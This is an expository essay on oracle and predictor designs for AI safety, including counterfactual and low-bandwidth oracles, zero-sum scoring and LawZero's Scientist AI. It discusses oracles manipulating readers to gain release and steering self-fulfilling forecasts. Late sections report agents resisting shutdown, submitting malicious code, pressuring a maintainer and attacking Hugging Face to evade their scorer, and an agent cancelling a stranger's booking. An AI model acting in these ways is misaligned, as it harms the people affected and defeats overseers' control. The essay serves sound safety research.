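Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer and rewards the oracle according to what happens afterwards. Its safety comes from restricting the oracle to a list of permitted answers. An oracle that can only reply "yes" or "no" is very unlikely to talk anyone into releasing it, however much it would gain from release.

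The short list does not stop the oracle from influencing the outcome it predicts, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies. Let $L$ be the list, $\varnothing$ a blank answer, $o$ the answer the oracle gives and $R(o')$ the reward that an answer $o'$ would earn. A question passes if

$$\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o')\mid o=\varnothing]=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}[R(o')].$$

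The oracle then gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, without the designers having to erase anything.

Two questions about the company show how much the wording matters. Suppose readers treat "no" as a forecast of 4 and "yes" as a forecast of 12, so the company earns 6.6 after "no" and 11.4 after "yes". If Alice asks whether it will earn more than 5, "yes" is right both when the oracle stays silent and when it answers "yes", while "no" would prove wrong, so the question passes. If she asks whether the company will earn more than 8, the right answer under silence is "no", but either answer comes true once the oracle gives it. The oracle can then choose whether the company earns 6.6 or 11.4, even though it sends only a single bit.

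Designers can use this kind of oracle for questions whose answers are hard to score on their own. For choosing a research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The contestant William_S, a joint winner with Wei Dai in the low-bandwidth category, applied the same idea to checking a plan for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and a random draw picks another. People then spend equal time on both, and the oracle earns its reward if its pick proves more useful.

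In both cases people judge the result, so the oracle can gain by choosing what will impress them. Another contestant acknowledged that a similar proposal rewarded apparent rather than actual insight. People may also work harder on the option they know the oracle chose. An entry about scientific experiments avoids this by having a program hide the oracle's ranking until independent experts have judged the completed experiments.

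The number of permitted answers limits how much the oracle can communicate, and that number can be larger than it seems. In Wei Dai's winning low-bandwidth entry, the oracle tells police where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned. Each permitted answer combines a coordinate on Earth with an item from a list of places to search there. If each coordinate covers a square 10 metres wide, there are about 5 trillion coordinates, so choosing one conveys about 42 bits, as much as nine random letters. It would be hard to persuade anyone with a location, but the oracle could still choose whose home the police enter.

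Combining short answers is dangerous too. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but they need to choose among 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is a message they consider safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released.

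Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a question to be split in two only if people can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. An engineer looking for a leak could ask which of 32 districts it is in, confirm the answer, and then ask which of 32 pipes is leaking. This wouldn't work for a password, because half a password can't be checked. A single oracle poses the same danger if it cares about later episodes, since a thousand yes/no answers carry about as much information as 200 random letters.

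### Two predictors scored against each other

If Alice is choosing between actions, she needs to know what would follow from each, and may not need a forecast of what will actually happen. Such conditional forecasts remove any influence that works only through her choice of action. But a single predictor rewarded for accuracy can then gain by misleading her about which action to choose, like the expert on solar and wind energy.

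Suppose Alice always takes the action with the best forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't depend on which outcomes she prefers, can guarantee that she takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. In their example, which Hudson retells, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor leads Alice to the better action and has an expected score of −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, she takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

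Choosing at random and dividing the score by the probability of the choice solves this, but Alice then has to take bad actions now and then. Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and subtract each one's score from the other's. If $a$ is the action taken, $q_a$ the true probabilities for that action and $p_{i,a}$ the forecast of predictor $i$, the first predictor expects to earn

$$s(p_{1,a},q_a)-s(p_{2,a},q_a),$$

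where $s$ is the expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule. When both are honest, each expects exactly 0 whichever action Alice takes, so a more predictable action no longer helps either of them.

Alice also needs a rule for combining the forecasts, and in Hudson's main version she considers only the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor claims that the better action has a 20% chance of success while the other honestly reports 50%, Alice still takes it, and the liar loses 0.22. If both claim 20%, she takes the worse action and both expect 0, but either could gain 0.22 by reporting honestly instead. Exaggeration also fails, because a predictor that claims a 60% chance for the worse action gets Alice to take it, then loses 0.25 to an honest rival.

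Hudson proves that in every equilibrium Alice takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that among symmetric rules only this kind of zero-sum scoring guarantees this. In the hospital example, the predictors would honestly report a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it, and the staff would provide the care. A single predictor would score better by claiming that extra care made death even more likely, because the staff would then withhold it, and the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

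Hudson also trained small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded influence over the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became most accurate about whichever action was chosen, but their forecasts for the other actions got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved for all actions and the decision-maker did better. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, but they do not show how a more capable model would behave.

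The most important assumption is that both predictors have the same information. Suppose the rival has no information and reports 50% for everything, and Alice averages the two forecasts, as Hudson also allows with two predictors. An informed predictor that reports honestly leads her to the better action, and its expected net score is 0. If it instead reports a 20% chance for the better action, the averages are 35% for that action and 37.5% for the worse one. Alice then takes the worse action, and the dishonest predictor's expected net score is 0.13.

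Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge. But under zero-sum scoring, if each copy assumes that the other's answer will always match its own, it expects a score of 0 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to be honest. The method therefore needs predictors that treat the rival's forecast as fixed.

Alice must also describe her actions in enough detail. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about particular dishes, which leaves the predictors free to influence what the diner orders. In the company example, Alice could treat each number she might publish as a separate action and keep the conditional forecasts private. The predictors would report a profit of 7.8 if she published 6, and 10.5 if she published 10.5. She could then choose a number that would come true. She could also publish 25 to push the profit up to 19.2, but then she,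 not the predictors, would be responsible for the false forecast.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig wants the oracle to predict what will happen once people have read its answer, since that is usually what they want to know. He accepts that the answer will influence them, because they consult the oracle in order to act on what they learn. But he worries that several answers may come true if announced, as with the bank, and that any freedom to choose among them would let hidden goals affect the world. He therefore has the oracle report a *set* of values determined by a fixed rule.

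The rule starts from how people would react to each possible report, including no report at all. A reader who receives a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. Heitzig asks for a set $C$ that contains exactly the results of all these possible readings:

$$C=\{f(C'):C'\subseteq C\},$$

where $f(C')$ is what would happen if people acted on the part $C'$. The empty set counts as a part, so $C$ always includes the result of silence. Many sets may satisfy the equation, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle has to report that one.

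The set can have gaps, so Heitzig also gives a version that allows only unbroken ranges. He proves a result for this version under two conditions: a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome, and a range never leads to a reaction outside the reactions to the single values in it. The answer is then the range from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by starting from that outcome and repeatedly updating the forecast.

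The company's outcome under silence is 6, and the updates follow the ladder's forecasts towards 10.5. The function $4.2+0.6p$ increases with $p$. If profits and forecasts must lie between 0 and 25, dividing everything by 25 gives the 0-to-1 scale that the proof uses. So if investors meet the condition on ranges, the oracle reports 6 to 10.5. If they react to the middle of that range, 8.25, the company earns 9.15, which is within the range.

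The range runs from the counterfactual oracle's answer to the self-fulfilling forecast, so Alice can see how much readers affect the profit. But it is wider than she needs, because once investors have read it, even the most cautious interpretation leads to a profit of 7.8. Profits between 6 and 7.8 make up 40% of the range and are included only because the rule requires the range to cover what would happen if the oracle sent no message. If reading the range unsettled investors so much that the company earned 5, the condition on ranges would fail, and the oracle would have to report a range that also included 5.

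When there are several self-fulfilling values, which of them the range can reach depends on the starting point. If the chance of a bank run without a forecast is 20%, the oracle reports 10% to 20% and cannot choose to announce a probable run. If the chance is 59%, the range is 10% to 59%, but at 61% it becomes 61% to 90%. Heitzig also offers a variant whose range includes every self-fulfilling value. For the bank, that range would cover at least 10% to 90%, which favours no outcome but gives the newspaper's readers very little information.

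Heitzig suggests building such an oracle by training a network to predict how people would react to each possible report, and having a separate search apply the rule. The designers would train the network only for accuracy, never on which answer the search selected. Heitzig leaves open how the network could learn about unpublished reports, since only the published report produces an outcome to learn from. The network's estimates also matter for safety. The network would not choose the answer, but if it somehow came to favour a bank run, it could get the higher range published by raising its estimate for silence from 59% to 61%.

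## Predictors without goals, and how oracle safety differs from agent safety

Heitzig's design needs a network that has no preference between a bank run and a quiet year. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead model their oracle as a reward-maximising agent in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a system that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In their model, the oracle makes a single decision about what to output, and one of its options is the message that gets it released.

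Neither oracle design changes the agent's goal. The counterfactual oracle would still choose the message that frees it if being free increased its reward, but it gets no reward when people read its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle would also choose that message, but its designers have left it off the list of allowed answers.

### An agent with very few actions

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more actions it can take, the more strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and the more intelligent it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle can take few actions, but it has strong preferences and unlimited intelligence.

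Fornasiere and colleagues say that a system prefers an outcome if it favours that outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it does if its designers give one class double weight. By this test, the product score gives an oracle a goal once people read its forecasts, because the score adds a bonus for high profits.

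Limiting the actions an AI can take prevents some harm by itself. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell an ABC News report about an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, and then could not put that person back. If the man had asked an oracle instead, it might have described the flaw, but nobody would have lost a place unless he had acted on the answer.

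The larger difference is that an agent's reward has to depend on the effects of its actions. If Alice buys an agent to raise a company's profit, it has to earn its reward by changing the company, so designers cannot cut the link from its actions through the profit to the reward. They have to get the goal right and keep the ability to stop the agent. A forecasting oracle can do its job without that link, which is why erasure is possible. An oracle that answers once and shuts down also never finds out whether an argument worked on Alice, whereas an agent can try one, see it fail and try another.

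### Whether the oracle weighs the effects of its answer

Making the reward independent of an answer's effects does not determine how a trained oracle picks its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle consequence-aware if it considers the effects of its answer when choosing it, and consequence-blind if it does not. The post considers an oracle trained on historical records, where none of its answers affected an outcome, so both kinds get the same training score. They may give different answers once Alice starts publishing forecasts. For the company that earns $4.2+0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$, an oracle that ignores its influence announces 6, while one that accounts for it and aims for a perfect score announces 10.5.

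An oracle that predicts an imaginary world can still know about the real one. The post compares this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and who may choose an answer that impresses their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world. Similarly, an oracle can forecast what happens if nobody reads its answer while knowing what Alice will do when she reads it. If it cares about anything in her world, such as getting easier questions later, it can use that knowledge to choose its answer.

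A consequence-blind oracle can also arrive at a self-fulfilling number if it knows that *some* oracle will publish a forecast but doesn't connect that oracle to itself. To predict the profit, it has to predict the other forecast, which depends on a further forecast, and so on. The post suggests stopping this chain by replacing the published forecast in the oracle's model with a simpler one. For example, if a standard statistical method would forecast 5, the oracle predicts a profit of $4.2+0.6\times5=7.2$.

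An oracle that knows its forecasts influence events need not exploit that influence. Suppose that two forecasts of an event, 80% and 30%, would each come true if announced. An oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because the outcome is then easier to predict. An oracle that has simply learned to report its honest estimate has no reason to favour either. The post argues for expecting the second kind. Both oracles have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out what to report, and that extra work never improved its score in training. The argument is plausible for a network trained on historical records, though simplicity is a weak guarantee that training will produce an honest oracle. The post concludes that an oracle unaware of any of its effects would be ideal, but that training is unlikely to produce one by default and nobody yet knew how to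 make it more likely.

### How the Scientist AI predictor works

Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because their proposed training process gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

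The first step is to label the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, including text written to persuade or deceive. Scientist AI's designers would rewrite each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. Measurements, proofs and the results of running a program count as factual. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim made by a named source at a certain time. "The Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society said that the Earth is flat", which is true. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if such claims flooded the internet, the Predictor would learn more about the people making them but would not necessarily treat the claims as true.

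The second step is to train the Predictor to estimate the truth behind the claims. Bengio and colleagues start from a prior $P_0$, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds before any data arrive, and update it on a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ records. The result is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

the probability of a statement $y$ in context $x$ given everything in the dataset. Suppose a company announces that it will earn more than 8. Before the announcement, the chance of this was 30%. Companies like this one make such announcements 90% of the time when they are true and 60% of the time when they are false. The posterior is then

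$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 39\%.$$

A system that imitated company announcements would say that profits will be high. The Predictor should answer 39%.

A second network, the Explainer, can suggest relevant unobserved facts, such as "the company has lost its largest customer". The Predictor judges how likely each suggestion is and what would follow from it. If it gives the loss a 20% chance, and a profit above 8 a 5% chance with the loss and a 47.5% chance without it, the weighted average is again 39%. When a company claims something, the Explainer must always include the possibility that the claim is true, so that training makes the Predictor estimate how likely claims are to be true as well as how likely somebody is to make them.

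In the third step, the designers separate forecasts from their effects. The Predictor learns to answer questions such as "What is the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints 90%?" It must treat the printed number as an intervention, something set from outside. If it instead observed that a newspaper had printed 90%, it could infer that the bank was already in trouble. A number set from outside is not evidence about the bank's past and can affect only what happens next. The Predictor can therefore forecast its own influence, but the designers don't use the results of a published forecast in the training run that produced it. They may add those results to a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary observations.

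Finally, a separate program called the Scaffold decides what to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail by asking how much an answer would raise the chance of some harm $H$ that the designers have specified. With $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, the increase is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{withhold}),$$

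where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and a negative difference counts as zero. The Scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure would cause harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7, meaning that an answer multiplies the odds of harm by more than 40.

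This rule assumes that silence is the safe choice. Silence is not safe in the hospital that gives no extra care when a prediction is missing, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying it. This requirement applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among saved versions. Training may still penalise a Predictor for forecasting those effects badly.

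Designers can easily overlook the ban on choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of a network) by their results. Suppose they have trained two checkpoints on historical data. One forecasts that the company will earn 6, and the other forecasts 10.5. The designers publish each forecast in a separate trial, compare it with the profit that follows, and keep the more accurate checkpoint. The first forecast is wrong by 1.8 and the second is exactly right, so they keep the second checkpoint, whose forecast came true because it was published. They never trained either checkpoint on readers' reactions, but choosing this way has the same effect as doing so. To meet the requirement, they would have to compare the checkpoints on the fixed dataset.

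The formal version uses symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. Let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the reshuffled question. The objective $J$, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, must satisfy

$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q),$$

and training must be exactly as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$, where $Q'$ is any Predictor that the next update might produce. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, training may not favour Predictors that bring about one over Predictors that bring about the other. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself has this symmetry. They do not demand it of every Predictor along the way, since a network with random starting weights will make lopsided errors.

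One of their examples shows how the symmetry limits steering. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step right or left at a time. It moves right with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. Swapping right and left leaves the prior unchanged. A Predictor with the symmetry that announces a 70% chance of moving right at position 3 must therefore announce 30% at position −3, and it must announce 50% at 0. It cannot steer the marker towards 5 from both 3 and −3, because it would have to announce a chance above 50% of moving right at both positions.

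It can, however, steer the marker towards 0, because a pull towards the middle is unchanged when mirrored. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also say that the formal property is hard to check from a system's answers, and that its exact relationship to the ban stated in words is an open question. For now, an engineer could audit only the ban stated in words.

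### What the safety theorem bounds

Even with an honest objective, training produces a network that only approximates the posterior, and its errors might be dangerous. The theorem bounds the probability that they are. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm $H$, calculated under the posterior $P_n$, by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers.

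They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that each band contains networks that fit about equally well. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. Then at every training step,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

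If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training raises this share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite and then averages over the bands. The important question is whether both numbers are small. The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail might have to let through 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a share of $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000.

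Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the guarantee depends heavily on how much coordination is needed. Neural networks generalise, so one that misjudges a certain kind of reply will probably misjudge thousands like it. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%, and training would only have to favour such networks a hundredfold for the bound to reach 100% and guarantee nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in geometric terms, writing that dangerous Predictors stop being rare if the errors that matter lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

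The argument against a large $C_{\text{bad}}$ is based on consequence-invariance. Training provides no signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only through an accidental link with something it does respond to, such as accuracy. This removes the most obvious reason for $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be large, but nobody has measured $C_{\text{bad}}$. Researchers could disprove a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for them, though failing to find any would not prove the claim.

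The bound also does not establish that an ideal Predictor would be safe. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a serious risk. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases add, a one-in-a-million chance becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the ideal posterior with its guardrail as a further condition that designers must check or assume.

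The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who deliberately misuse accurate answers, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. It also covers only one Predictor at a time. Two disinterested Predictors could therefore still push each other towards a self-fulfilling forecast without any manipulation, as Alice's and Bob's oracles did in the earlier example.

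### Whether goals could form anyway

Even a harmless training signal may leave a network with a goal of its own. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent, and doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids the second problem because its Predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own published answers.

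Bengio and colleagues respond to the concern about hidden goals with the counting argument. A network that pursued a harmful goal would have to give many wrong but mutually consistent answers about safety, and few networks at any given loss would do so. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that such predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors. Bengio and colleagues would also start training from random weights instead of an existing language model, which may already have acquired human-like drives from human text.

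The rarity of a kind of network doesn't show that training will avoid it, because accurate networks are also extremely rare among random ones and training finds them anyway. Comparing only networks with equal loss partly answers this objection. But *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises another difficulty, which is that if training never rewards a goal, it may never penalise it either. Bengio and colleagues try to solve this by requiring that the posterior be the only Predictor with zero loss, and that a substantial share of the training questions be about harm, so that a network that lied on those questions would have a higher loss. However, the posterior is far too complex to compute exactly, so training can't compare the network's answers with it directly. Training can check that the answers agree with each other and with the data, but this may miss errors that an ideal objective would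 catch.

A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is whether a network reports what it has worked out internally. The Explainer has to put its assumptions into words, and the Predictor's judgments of them feed into the answer, so some hidden reasoning should become visible. Bengio and colleagues accept that this does not fully solve the problem, since a network may have knowledge it cannot express as statements. In his talk, Bengio argued that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. This is less reassuring for a guardrail than for a forecaster, because if the network fails to use what it knows about a particular toxin, its estimate will be based on the risk of similar questions, which may be low enough for the Scaffold to release the answer.

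### Who chooses among self-fulfilling answers

A Predictor can estimate the chance of a bank run for each number that a newspaper might print, and none of those estimates requires it to choose. Somebody still has to decide what to print. Bengio and colleagues ask the Scaffold to look for a forecast $q$ that agrees with the Predictor's estimate of what happens after its release:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{the Scaffold releases } q\big).$$

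For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. Heitzig, whose own oracle reports a range in such cases, points out that the Scaffold, rather than the Predictor, now chooses among them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Scaffold should choose, because it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

Reasonable criteria for choosing a forecast can give very different answers. Bengio and colleagues would allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper prints 60%, and a run becomes six times as likely as with the 10% forecast. Choosing the better outcome for people brings back the problem of specifying what is good for them, which *Underspecification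 of Oracle AI* presented oracles as a possible way to avoid. But for a bank run, designers would at least write down the value judgment, so others could object to it.

When no forecast comes true, the Scaffold may release the one with the smallest error. In the Covid-19 example, officials impose distancing exactly when the announced probability exceeds 50%. The forecast with the smallest error is then 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points, and auditing the criterion would not make it useful.

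### Agents built around the Predictor

An honest predictor can become part of an agent with very little extra code. A program could ask the Predictor what the company's profit would be after each permitted forecast, then publish the forecast with the highest predicted profit. This would mislead investors, just as Alice could by publishing 25, even though the Predictor's answers would all be accurate and none would be chosen for its effects.

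Bengio and colleagues accept this and want any goals to be in the Scaffold, where people can read them. In Lu and Bengio's proposal, an agent makes plans and the Predictor supervises it. For instance, before the agent installs a software patch, the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software can then allow the action, require a new plan or call in a person.

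When an agent searches for plans, the Predictor's honest mistakes become more dangerous. If the guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000 and the agent proposes 50,000 of them, about five will get through. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, if it keeps searching until a plan passes. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

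Commercial pressure also favours agents. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI is that the world wants agents and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio believes that newer work can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the published safety case does not cover larger agents of this kind and that researchers are working on extending it to them. According to Wiblin, critics also worry that leading systems are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

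None of LawZero's publications described here reports a test of a Predictor trained to the full design. Bengio and colleagues state what the data labelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they leave empirical tests to future work. They suggest first fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data and checking whether it becomes more honest. This would be a useful test of the labelling, but not of the argument that begins with random weights.

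### Agents, oracles and predictors compared

The table compares an agent rewarded for outcomes, two oracles rewarded for accuracy, and the Predictor. It assumes that the second oracle cares only about one episode and that its answers cannot bias the lottery or leak after an erasure. It also assumes that the Predictor's training meets the requirements above.

| | Agent | Oracle paid when read | Oracle paid only when unread | Consequence-invariant predictor |
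|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people | Gains if it serves the goal | Gains if reactions raise the score | No gain | Never rewarded in training |
| Resisting shutdown | Gains while the goal is unfinished | Depends on the scoring rule | No gain | Never rewarded in training |
| Acquiring resources | Gains for almost any goal | Gains if they improve the forecast or the outcome's fit to it | Gains only if they improve the forecast | Never rewarded, though a Scaffold may seek them |
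| Tampering with the reward | Gains | Gains | Gains if it can reach the scorer | No reward after deployment |
| Misuse by people | Can carry out a harmful plan | Can improve the plan | Can improve the plan | Can improve the plan unless the guardrail intervenes |

The agent's entries describe behaviour researchers have already seen. Lu and Bengio describe a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, invented online identities to support it, and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the case shows what an agent may do with few restrictions. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which some advanced models resisted shutdown when their tasks were incomplete.

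For an oracle rewarded when its message is read, shutdown matters if it comes before the scorer has issued the reward. Suppose shutdown sets the reward to 0. Under squared error, no score is better than 0, so shutdown never lowers the oracle's reward and may raise it. Under the product score, an accurate forecast of 10.5 scores 110.25, so the oracle gains from wording that persuades Alice to keep it running. An oracle rewarded only when its message is unread gains nothing by persuading her, because its reward is fixed at zero before she reads the message.

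That "no gain" claim holds for one episode. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that, among oracles with longer aims, one that maximises its total accuracy would have an incentive to stay on and receive a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would have an incentive to avoid any further questions.

Erasure removes the reward for getting money or power from readers, but more data or computing time would improve a forecast even if nobody read it. A commenter under *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that a powerful optimiser told to find the truth might collect knowledge and computers to do so. A counterfactual oracle would need some way to obtain them before it answered, so isolation still matters. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system has no drive to settle open questions, and that when two theories fit the data equally well, it averages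 their predictions instead of seeking an experiment. A Scaffold that can search databases or run simulations is different, because Bengio and colleagues would judge any learned component that chooses such tools by how much it reduces error. More tools would be useful to that component, so designers would have to limit what it can reach.

The OpenAI agents that tried to deceive their scorer show how far an agent may go to have a success recorded. Lu and Bengio report that these agents had found a shortcut to the right answers and attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer would check their work. They were trying to evade an inspection of their methods, but the scorer checked only their answers. A deployed Predictor has no such reward to protect. During training, though, a machine still has to calculate the Predictor's loss, and Alex Turner's objection to a physical scorer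 applies in principle to that machine.

Misuse is the only row in which better forecasts make things worse. Either oracle would answer the toxin question honestly, because neither reward depends on what the user does with the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI might be safe enough if users could ask only about facts and could not ask how people would behave, since "What would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a request for instructions. But a strict ban on questions about behavior would also block the newspaper's question, because a bank run consists of depositors deciding to withdraw their money.
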